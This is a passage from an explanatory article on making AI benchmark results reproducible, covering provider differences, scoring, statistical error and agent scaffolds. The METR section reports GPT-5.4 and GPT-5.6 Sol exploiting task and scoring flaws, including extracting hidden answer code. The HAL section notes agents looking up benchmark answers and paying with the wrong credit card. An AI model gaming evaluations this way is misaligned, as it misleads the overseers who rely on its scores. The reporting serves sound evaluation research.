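Even a perfect adapter can't control what happens after the request arrives. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so many providers may serve the same model. Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider matters by running five open models on GPQA-Diamond: gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. For each model, it varied only the provider and averaged four runs. It retried failed requests up to three times and marked the answer wrong if every retry failed. OpenRouter paid for the requests on its platform but had no say over the article.

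Scores differed between providers for all five models. GLM-4.6 had a very wide range. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reads Epoch AI's chart of 15 providers as showing around 80% for Together and for Fireworks' own API, and less than 40% for Mancer and AtlasCloud. Epoch AI found several causes:

| What went wrong | Where |
|---|---|
| The provider rejected requests because there were too many | Mainly GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, at providers including DeepInfra, Parasail and Fireworks |
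| Replies came back empty or cut off before reaching the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| The real token limit was lower than the advertised one | Providers including SiliconFlow and Cerebras |
| The reasoning-effort setting got lost | gpt-oss at Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, which performed the same at all three levels |
| No reply arrived within ten minutes | A few requests |
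| The model repeated itself until it reached the limit | Rare |

Fireworks did well through its own API but had two kinds of failure through OpenRouter, so the route affects results as well as the provider. Epoch AI also left out some providers whose token limits were too low, since gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond.

Providers had more trouble with GLM-4.6 than with the older Qwen3, and Epoch AI says that bugs often accompany a new release and disappear over time. But most people want to see independent scores in the weeks after a release. The testing company Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern with gpt-oss-120B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. In a version of its chart that Willison described, eight of eleven providers had a median score of 93.3%, while Parasail had 90.0%, Google Vertex 83.3% and Amazon 80.0%. Two of the eight, Groq and Microsoft's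 Azure, had scored lower in an earlier version. They were serving the same published model, so their scores probably improved because they served it better.

An aggregator such as OpenRouter may also send calls for one model to several providers within a single test. Inspect requests that OpenRouter use the same provider for all the calls for one question, but different questions may still go to different providers unless the tester names a provider and turns off automatic switching.

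### What to do with failed requests

Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong because it was testing the providers, and a customer who gets no reply has no use for the model's ability. In a comparison of models, the same rule mixes up two quantities. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly when it gets the chance, and a share f of the requests fail at random, its score is

score = a × (1 − f)

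A model with an accuracy of 80% would score 40% if half its requests failed and the harness counted them as wrong answers. Retrying straight away helps little when the provider is overloaded, because it will probably reject the next request too. If each attempt instead failed independently with a probability of one half, four attempts would leave only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the questions unanswered.

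Leaving failed requests out of the average can be just as misleading. Suppose a model would get 70 of 80 easy questions right and 10 of 20 hard ones, for a true score of 80%. The hard questions need long replies, and all 20 time out. Counting the timeouts as wrong gives a score of 70%, and leaving them out gives 87.5% (70 of 80).

For its regular benchmark results, Epoch AI reports a score only when no errors remain, except in pathological cases. This is the better rule for comparing models, but the tester should define what counts as an error before the run. The harness should repeat a request if the provider rejected it, had a server fault or cut the reply short, because these are the provider's failures. A model that repeats itself until it reaches a generous token limit has failed, and its answer should count as wrong. Refusals should have their own column in the results, with the model's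 own refusals listed separately from those of a provider's filter. A harness must never repeat a request because the answer was wrong, since that would give the model extra attempts.

### When a model changes but its name does not

Providers sometimes change which model a name refers to. DeepSeek retired the name `deepseek-v4-flash` on September 10, 2026, but it still accepts requests that use the name and answers them with a newer model, V4.1 Flash. A tester who ran the same script in August and October would have tested two models under one name. Mistral similarly redirects requests for its retired Magistral models to Mistral Medium 3.5 and Small 4. Some names, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, are designed to refer to different models over time.

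A dated name, such as `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`, is safer, but the service around the model can also change. Perplexity's Sonar used to search the web for every request. Since Perplexity moved it to a new API, it searches only when the request includes a search tool. If a harness sent a quiz about recent events without a search tool, Sonar could look up the answers under the old set-up but not under the new one, although the model's name is still `sonar`.

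### Checking that a provider serves the model faithfully

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, had a commercial reason to investigate providers, because its models look bad when a provider runs them badly. Users kept reporting odd benchmark scores for its K2 Thinking model. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these cases came from wrong sampling settings, so the company made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0. It then found widespread differences between its API and those of other companies.

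Its first tool, K2-Vendor-Verifier, concentrated on tool calls. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the procedure: the program sends a fixed set of conversations to the provider and compares its tool calls with those that Moonshot AI's own API made. Moonshot AI measures the agreement on when to call a tool with an F1 score. If b is the number of prompts on which both call a tool, v the number on which only the other provider does and m the number on which only Moonshot AI's API does, then

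F1 = 2b / (2b + v + m)

With b = 90, v = 10 and m = 10, the result is 180 / 200, or 0.90. The verifier also checks whether each call has the required format. At a temperature of 1.0, some disagreement is normal even between two good copies, so a score slightly below 1 doesn't prove a fault.

The tool has helped find faults. An engineer used it to investigate why Kimi K2's tool calls did not work properly in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from vLLM, recommends versions of the model with corrected chat templates.

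Moonshot AI released a broader version, Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6. It first checks that the provider enforces the right settings. It then runs two tests with images, the tool-call test, a software-engineering test that Moonshot AI has not published, and AIME 2025. The long replies on AIME expose memory faults and damage from quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. Moonshot AI's own API scored 98.4% on AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The full procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot AI also lets providers test their systems before a model's release and plans a public leaderboard of their results.

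All these tests use the developer's own API as the reference, so they would not reveal a fault in that API. They also show only how a provider behaved during the test. For a more independent check, a tester can run the open model locally and compare the outputs, but Epoch AI points out that this requires a correct local installation, knowledge of the provider's software, and settings such as the random seed that not every provider offers. Testers can avoid some of this work by using the Artificial Analysis Endpoint Accuracy Index, which expresses each provider's results on three benchmarks as a percentage of a reference provider's, with a 95% confidence interval. None of these methods works for a closed model that only its developer serves, because there is no second copy to compare.

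### What a provider must expose

For a fair test, a tester needs at least the following from each provider:

- a fixed name for each model version, and an error message, instead of a substitute model, once that version is gone;
- the name of the model and the company that produced each reply, including any fallback, and for open models the numerical precision and serving software;
- the settings that the model actually used, including the default reasoning effort, with an error for any setting that the API does not support;
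- the true limits on input and output, set high enough for the model to finish;
- a way to return earlier reasoning to the model, in readable or encrypted form;
- native tool calls, with clear rules on whether a request can require one;
- the reason each reply ended, with separate codes for a finished answer, the token limit, a content filter and a server fault;
- enough capacity to complete the benchmark without rejected requests;
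- dated notice of any change to the model, its default settings or its filters.

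## How can scoring be made reproducible?

After a provider returns a complete reply, the harness marks it. A tester who saves the replies and scores them again should get exactly the same marks. Running the model again usually produces different replies, so a score also needs an estimate of how much it could vary by chance.

### Matching text

A text-matching scorer compares the extracted answer with the stored target, usually after standardizing both, for example by converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation, so that "Paris." matches "paris". The method takes little compute, anyone can read the rule, and the same reply always gets the same mark.

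Even after correct extraction, the comparison can go wrong. An exact match rejects "0.5" if the target is "1/2". For short free-text answers, many scorers give partial credit with an F1 score over words. If the reply has r words, the target has t and they share c, then

F1 = 2c / (r + t)

If the target is "New York City", the reply "New York" scores 4/5, or 0.80, and "not New York City" scores 6/7, or 0.86. Anyone who reruns the scorer will get the same two numbers, with the wrong answer scoring higher.

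A comparison rule cannot correct for errors in the answer key. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton researchers to draft US guidance on benchmark testing, describes one such case. The researchers were measuring how well agents could predict which tasks they would fail. Grading errors in the customer-service benchmark tau-bench made some agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. The prediction scores improved for almost every agent on a checked subset without the known errors.

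A tester can check a text-matching scorer by running it, after every change to the code, on written test replies whose correct marks are known. These can include right answers in unusual forms and wrong answers that contain the right words. The tester should also read a sample of real replies from each model, because a rule that works for all the others may mismark a model with an unusual style. If every strong model gets the same question wrong, the answer key may be wrong.

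### Running tests

For programming tasks, the harness can score an answer by running it. On SWE-bench, it puts the project in an isolated environment, applies the model's change and runs a set of tests. The change is marked correct if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do, so two models can both succeed with completely different code.

A score is reliable only if the tests match the instructions. Suppose the instructions ask for a function that removes duplicates from a list without changing the order, and the test calls a function named `dedupe`. A model that names its function `remove_duplicates` will fail, even though the instructions didn't specify a name. If the test checks only that [1, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2], a function that also sorts the list will pass, even though it would turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] instead of [3, 1].

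OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes broken problems as common enough to count as a standard risk. Its examples include missing files, unreliable services, tests that demand unstated details, and a project history that contains the correct fix. An unreliable service also makes scores random, since the same code may pass on one run and fail on another.

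The simplest checks are to run the benchmark's own reference solution, which must pass, and an empty submission, which must fail. Repeating the reference solution exposes tests that fail at random, but it can take many runs. A test that fails 5% of the time will pass 20 runs in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. It takes 59 runs to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. The reference solution will not reveal a test that wrongly rejects other correct solutions, because whoever wrote the test probably had the reference solution in mind. Somebody has to read the failed answers to find ones that should have passed.

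### Grader models

A grader model receives the question, the reply and usually a reference answer or a list of criteria, and returns a mark. It can recognize that "one half" means 0.5, and it can mark essays, which have too many acceptable answers to list. But according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), grader models tend to favour answers that are long or confident, appear in a particular position, or were written by the grader itself. A grader that prefers long answers would therefore favour a company whose models write longer replies.

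Researchers usually check a grader by having people mark some of the same answers. Simple agreement can be misleading if nearly all the answers are right, so many researchers use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A grader can have a high kappa with human markers and still produce a false gap between two models. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and each gets 700 right. The grader agrees with the human markers on everything except 60 wrong answers from the first model, which it passes because they are long and confidently worded. It therefore scores the first model at 76% and the second at 70%. Its agreement with the humans is 97% and its kappa is 0.93, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The six-point gap comes entirely from the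 grader's bias, but it would be easy to mistake for a real difference, because equally good models and an unbiased grader would produce a gap that large in fewer than one comparison in 250.

Arawjo found the same problem in simulations. For many measures of agreement on numerical marks, the risk of a false finding was highest when the grader and humans agreed almost perfectly. One likely reason is that a consistent grader adds so little random noise that even a slight bias looks significant, whereas a careless grader's noise hides small differences. For pass-or-fail marks and kappa, the risk fell but did not disappear.

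A better use of the human marks is to correct the score. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, a method that estimates the grader's bias from a random sample and subtracts it. In its basic form:

corrected score = average grader mark on all answers + average of (human mark − grader mark) on the sample

If people marked a further 100 answers from the first model in the example, they would expect to find about six that the grader had wrongly passed. The correction of about −6 points would return the score to 70%. The standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate strays by chance, would be about 2.7 points, compared with 4.6 if the tester used only the 100 human marks. The grader is therefore still useful if its marks match human marks reasonably closely. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between the two should be at least 0.4, and that a grader below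 0.2 is too poor to use. The human-marked sample should not include answers that the tester used to improve the grader's prompt, because the grader will look more accurate on those than it really is.

A provider can replace the grader behind an undated model name, just as it can replace the model being tested, and this alone may raise or lower scores. The tester can check whether a new version marks differently by running it on a fixed set of human-marked answers. If the old grader passes 72 of 100 such answers and the new one passes 68, old and new scores are not comparable, and the tester should have the new grader mark the saved replies of every model. An open model is a safer grader in this respect because the tester can keep a copy of its weights.

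### Why do identical requests get different answers?

The same request often produces different text even at a temperature of zero, where the software always chooses the most probable token. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the cause is a combination of rounding and the number of other people using the server.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up many products for each token, and a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch size changes, the software may divide these sums differently between the parts of the processor, which slightly changes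 the probabilities of the tokens. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may then pick the other one, and the rest of its text will be based on that different token.

Identical requests to a model can give different results because the batch size, the number of requests processed together, changes between them, and users can't see it. A popular alternative explanation is that the processor's parallel parts may finish in a different order each time. But Thinking Machines, an AI company, points out that repeating the same multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gives identical results to the last digit.

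The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Thinking Machines then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed versions.

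Only someone who controls the server can make this change, so a tester who uses a company's API has to run each question several times instead. Repeated runs are useful even with a perfectly repeatable server, because the reply it repeats may be a lucky one.

### The standard error of a score

In Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the starting point is to treat a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share s̄ of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

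SE = √( s̄ (1 − s̄) / n )

A score of 77% on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, in the middle of the range that Epoch AI found for gpt-oss, gives

SE = √( 0.77 × 0.23 / 198 ) ≈ 0.030

or about 3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 71% to 83%.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and on many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once, so the benchmark provides less information than 9,622 independent questions would. Miller treated each passage as a cluster and added up the correlations within it. In results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

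Most authors don't report any of this. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% included any statistics.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose models A and B both take the 198 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 142 | 14 |
| A wrong | 6 | 36 |

A gets 156 right (78.8%) and B gets 148 (74.7%). They differ on 20 questions, which split 14 to 6, and the gap is 8/198, or 4.0 points. If all we had were the two scores, we would have to treat them as independent samples:

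SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ) ≈ √( 2.9² + 3.1² ) ≈ 4.2 points

The gap is smaller than its standard error, so it tells us very little. But the models took the same test, and we can subtract their marks question by question. Let d_i be A's mark on question i minus B's. It is 1 on 14 questions, −1 on six and 0 on the other 178. With d̄ as the average difference,

SE = √( Σ (d_i − d̄)² / (n (n − 1)) ) ≈ √( 19.68 / (198 × 197) ) ≈ 0.022

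or about 2.2 points, roughly half as much. A hard question tends to lower both scores and an easy one to raise both, and subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common. In Miller's notation, the variance of the gap falls by twice the covariance of the two models' scores, divided by n. The more the models agree about which questions are hard, the more a tester gains by giving them the same ones.

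Even so, the gap is only 1.8 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. A more exact test gives even weaker evidence of a difference. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 disputed questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen 11.5% of the time. The standard-error method gives about 7%, but it relies on an approximation that works well for thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred.

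If the same pattern continued on a longer test, the gap would reach 1.96 standard errors at about 235 questions with pairing, and about 840 without it. For an expensive benchmark, that is a strong reason to publish the mark for every question. Outsiders who have only the published averages must use the larger standard error, even if both laboratories used the same questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, offers paired and clustered analysis so that testers do not have to write their own.

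Leaderboards add another difficulty because they encourage comparisons between every pair of models. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still find about 12 differences on average. Arawjo's own software, evalstats, widens the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons and groups models it can't tell apart into the same band.

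### What do repeated runs fix?

A score varies for two reasons: the benchmark might have contained other questions, and the model might have given other answers. Let x_i be the model's long-run success rate on question i and σ_i² the variance of its mark on that question from one run to the next. If the model answers each question K times,

variance of the score = ( Var(x) + average σ_i² / K ) / n

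More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ_i² is 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead, even though that removes most of the variation between runs. Take a set of true-or-false questions with the same even spread of success rates. At temperature zero, a model always gets a question right if it would have been right 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would have been right 40% of the time. Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at the original temperature. The tester has gained no precision and can no longer reduce the error by repeating the questions.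 The lower temperature may also change the average score, in which case the tester is measuring a somewhat different system.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether the choice of questions should count as a source of error depends on what the score is for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem in a February 2026 report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report separates two quantities that a single percentage usually conflates. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark might have contained.

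Suppose a model always gets 138 of a benchmark's 198 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 30. Its expected score is 77%. If we only want to estimate its accuracy on these 198 questions (benchmark accuracy), the uncertainty comes entirely from the 30 questions where its answers vary. If we want to estimate its accuracy on the wider set of questions that these represent (generalized accuracy), the result also depends on which 198 questions were chosen.

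| | Standard error with one run | Standard error with ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |

A company can find out whether a new version of its model does better on a particular test by running the test more times, but a customer who wants to know which of two models is better at science needs more questions. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy.

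Keller and colleagues also propose a more efficient way to estimate generalized accuracy, with a generalized linear mixed model. Statisticians in other fields have long used such models, but few AI evaluators do. In its simplest form, a model of this type describes the probability p that AI system m answers question q correctly as

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a_m + b_q

Here a_m is the system's ability and b_q is the easiness of the question, which the method treats as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. A system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering an average question correctly and a 50% chance on a hard one with b_q = −2. After estimating the abilities and the spread of question easiness, the evaluator averages p over the bell curve to get the generalized accuracy.

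The researchers tried this on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, which they tested on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual version of MMLU). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the ordinary averages, but had narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the bell curve, and may be wrong if those assumptions are wrong. The method offers some ways of checking them.

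The mixed model also revealed differences that an average hides. A set of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic task, their answers to the same question varied more from run to run. More runs would therefore help more with the logic task, and more questions would help more with the table task. On GPQA-Diamond, the questions that were hard for the models were often not the ones the question-writers had labelled hard, so either different questions are hard for models and people or the labels are poor.

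### GPT-5.4 and the marks it should not have received

All of these methods assume that a pass means the model did the task. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sometimes passed without doing the task.

METR measures agents by their time horizon. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs and h is the time horizon, the curve has the form

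probability of success = 1 / ( 1 + (t / h)^β )

where β sets how steeply success falls as the tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring, and staff also look for such runs by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the marks.

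According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's successes at first suggested a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of these successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring, and when METR discounted them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. More runs would not have exposed the error, because an agent that has found such a flaw can exploit it every time.

The problem was larger with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June. It had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had run with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates from the same runs:

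| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the attempts in which the agent cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which affect the curve's position most. Counting those attempts as failures is stricter, but it assumes that an agent that cheated could not have done the task honestly. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of what the model could do.

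## What must be held fixed when the model is an agent?

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its own standard scaffold. With different tools or a different control loop, the same model might have reached a different time horizon. An agent test also needs a computing environment and limits on steps, tokens and time. Two evaluators can run the same model on the same tasks and still differ in all of these.

When the model is an agent, the scorer usually checks the state of the environment instead of the agent's last message, which may be wrong about what the agent did. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its work with "Your flight has been booked". The agent succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

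### One bug fix, from container to test result

Suppose a Python library for handling dates crashes on February 29, and the task is to repair it. A test in the style of SWE-bench would go through these steps:

1. The harness starts a container, an isolated environment with the library's code and the other software it needs. Evaluators can give the container different amounts of memory and processing power. They can also allow or block internet access, and keep or remove the project's later history, which may include the real fix.
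2. The scaffold gives the model the bug report, some general instructions and a list of tools. One scaffold might provide only a command line, and another a file editor and a search tool as well.
3. The model asks for a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats, perhaps dozens of times. A long run can outgrow the amount of text that the model can read at once, and scaffolds handle this differently. Terminus-2, the reference scaffold of the agent-testing framework Harbor, replaces the middle of the conversation with a summary when fewer than 8,000 tokens of space remain.
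4. The run ends when the model declares the job finished or reaches a limit. If it needs 60 steps to find and repair the fault, it will fail under a limit of 50 and may pass under a limit of 100.
5. The scaffold submits the changed code. Some scaffolds produce several versions and choose one, which gives the model extra attempts.
6. The harness runs the project's tests, which the model has not seen. If the tests have a time limit, a correct repair could fail on a slow machine.
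7. The harness averages the results. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of trouble with its infrastructure. The public leaderboard counts a missing task as a failure, as Bulut (2026) explains in *Model or Scaffold?*. A model that solved 334 tasks would score 70.0% out of 477 and 66.8% out of 500.

### How much of the score comes from the scaffold?

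On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The gaps are larger on the public leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that, for models listed there with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst results is 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, listed with nine scaffolds, solved 168 tasks with the worst and 317 with the best, a gap of 29.8 points.

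Not all of that is due to the scaffold. When a team submitted the same model and scaffold on different dates, the median range was 5.4 points. Single runs also differ when nothing has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs of SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three models and two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run of each task was counted.

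Bulut estimated the contributions of models and scaffolds with the same kind of mixed model that NIST's researchers used, but divided an agent's ability into three parts:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = μ_m + γ_s + δ_ms − b_j

Here p is the probability that model m in scaffold s solves task j, and b_j is the task's difficulty. The model contributes μ_m and the scaffold γ_s. The last part, δ_ms, is how much better or worse this particular pair does than its two members would suggest, and it also absorbs differences between runs. The shares of the variation in ability were:

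| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 usable runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks on a computer's command line | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The 38% is hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a company submits its model only in its own scaffold, no statistical method can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The 35 overlapping runs are better evidence, but they include only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the scaffold's share is wide, from 2% to 39%.

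The scaffold's 14% share can still make a large difference to the result. On a task that an average agent in those 35 runs solves half the time, a model one standard deviation better would raise the probability of success to about 91%, and a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise it to about 72%. The model's share is also large partly because the models differ so much. The leaderboard's runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their scores range from 0.4% to 79.2%. The scaffold would account for a larger share among the leading models of a single month, which differ much less.

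The pair term matters most for fair comparison because it can change the order of models. Among the 35 overlapping runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in an agent built by the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that agent, compared with 38 to 39% in two other scaffolds. Bulut could compare two models in the same two scaffolds 15 times, and their order changed in only two of those comparisons, both times with small gaps.

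### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A leaderboard of voluntary submissions contains only the pairs of model and scaffold that people chose to submit. Properly separating the model's effect from the scaffold's requires running the missing combinations. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, with 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Earlier evaluations had tested four or more of those models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

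The HAL harness requires a scaffold to provide just one function, which receives a task and returns an answer. The harness handles everything else, including the environment, logging and cost tracking. It can use hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

The team compared a specialized scaffold with a generalist one that used the same set-up everywhere. The specialized scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce a published study from its code and data. The second result is much weaker. If each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would happen about 15% of the time, compared with 0.6% for 11 to 1.

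On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so choosing either scaffold as the standard would have favoured one company. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.577).

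Costs varied far more than accuracy. Running Online Mind2Web cost $171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse, but the two setups differed in accuracy by two points. Higher reasoning effort did not reliably improve accuracy, which stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues then searched part of the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find specified behaviour. When people checked samples of the runs it had flagged, they agreed with 87 to 100% of the flags, though this doesn't show how much it missed. The logs revealed several problems that the scores had hidden:

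- The official tau-bench repository included a scaffold whose solved examples came from the test itself. The team discovered this after spending about $1,000 on runs with it, and threw out all the results.
- On AssistantBench, a test of web research, the benchmark told agents to return a blank answer if they found nothing, while the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the scorer treated it as a wrong answer.
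- Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of doing the task.
- Some agents paid for a flight with the wrong credit card, which costs no more marks than harmlessly giving up.
- In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The team couldn't tell how many of these tasks the agent would otherwise have completed.

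Most HAL scores come from a single run because repeated runs were too expensive. On a 50-task benchmark, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. Individual HAL scores are therefore less informative than patterns that hold across many models.

### Two Opus models on CORE-Bench

In December 2025, the HAL team reported what happened when it replaced its own CORE-Agent with Anthropic's Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives these results, before any correction of the marking:

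| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |

Opus 4.1, the older model, led Opus 4.5 by nine points in CORE-Agent but trailed it by 36 in Claude Code. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer of the benchmark's 45 tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, a difference that may be chance. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more, which is too many to be chance. Opus 4.5 also cost less to run in Claude Code. The leaderboard's page *Claude Code* puts the cost there at $87, and its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* puts the cost in CORE-Agent at $169.

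The team wasn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

Marking errors may also have contributed to the gap. The team found that the scorer had rejected correct answers to eight tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison on a corrected version with 39 tasks, where Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code, a gap of 7.6 points. The two versions don't contain the same tasks, and Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning only in Claude Code, so we can't say how much of the original gap was due to marking.

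The corrected benchmark had a new large gap between scaffolds, this time for a different company's model. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. But Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent and only 92.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, so a developer's scaffold is not always the best for its model. The causes of failure also differed between scaffolds. In CORE-Agent, 14 of 26 failures came from calculating the wrong quantity, which never happened in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. Most of OpenCode's 20 failures came from running out of time on repeated repairs or failing to install the necessary software.

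### Tokens, money and time

An agent with a larger token budget can explore more, notice mistakes and try again. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. In AISI's own cybersecurity tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

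In AISI's cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(budget)

The slope b differs between models and tends to be steeper for newer ones. Suppose an older model scores 40% with 2.5 million tokens and gains three points each time the token budget doubles, while a newer one scores 42% and gains six. After four doublings, at 40 million tokens, they score 52% and 66%. The gap grows from two points to 14, even though both comparisons give the models equal budgets.

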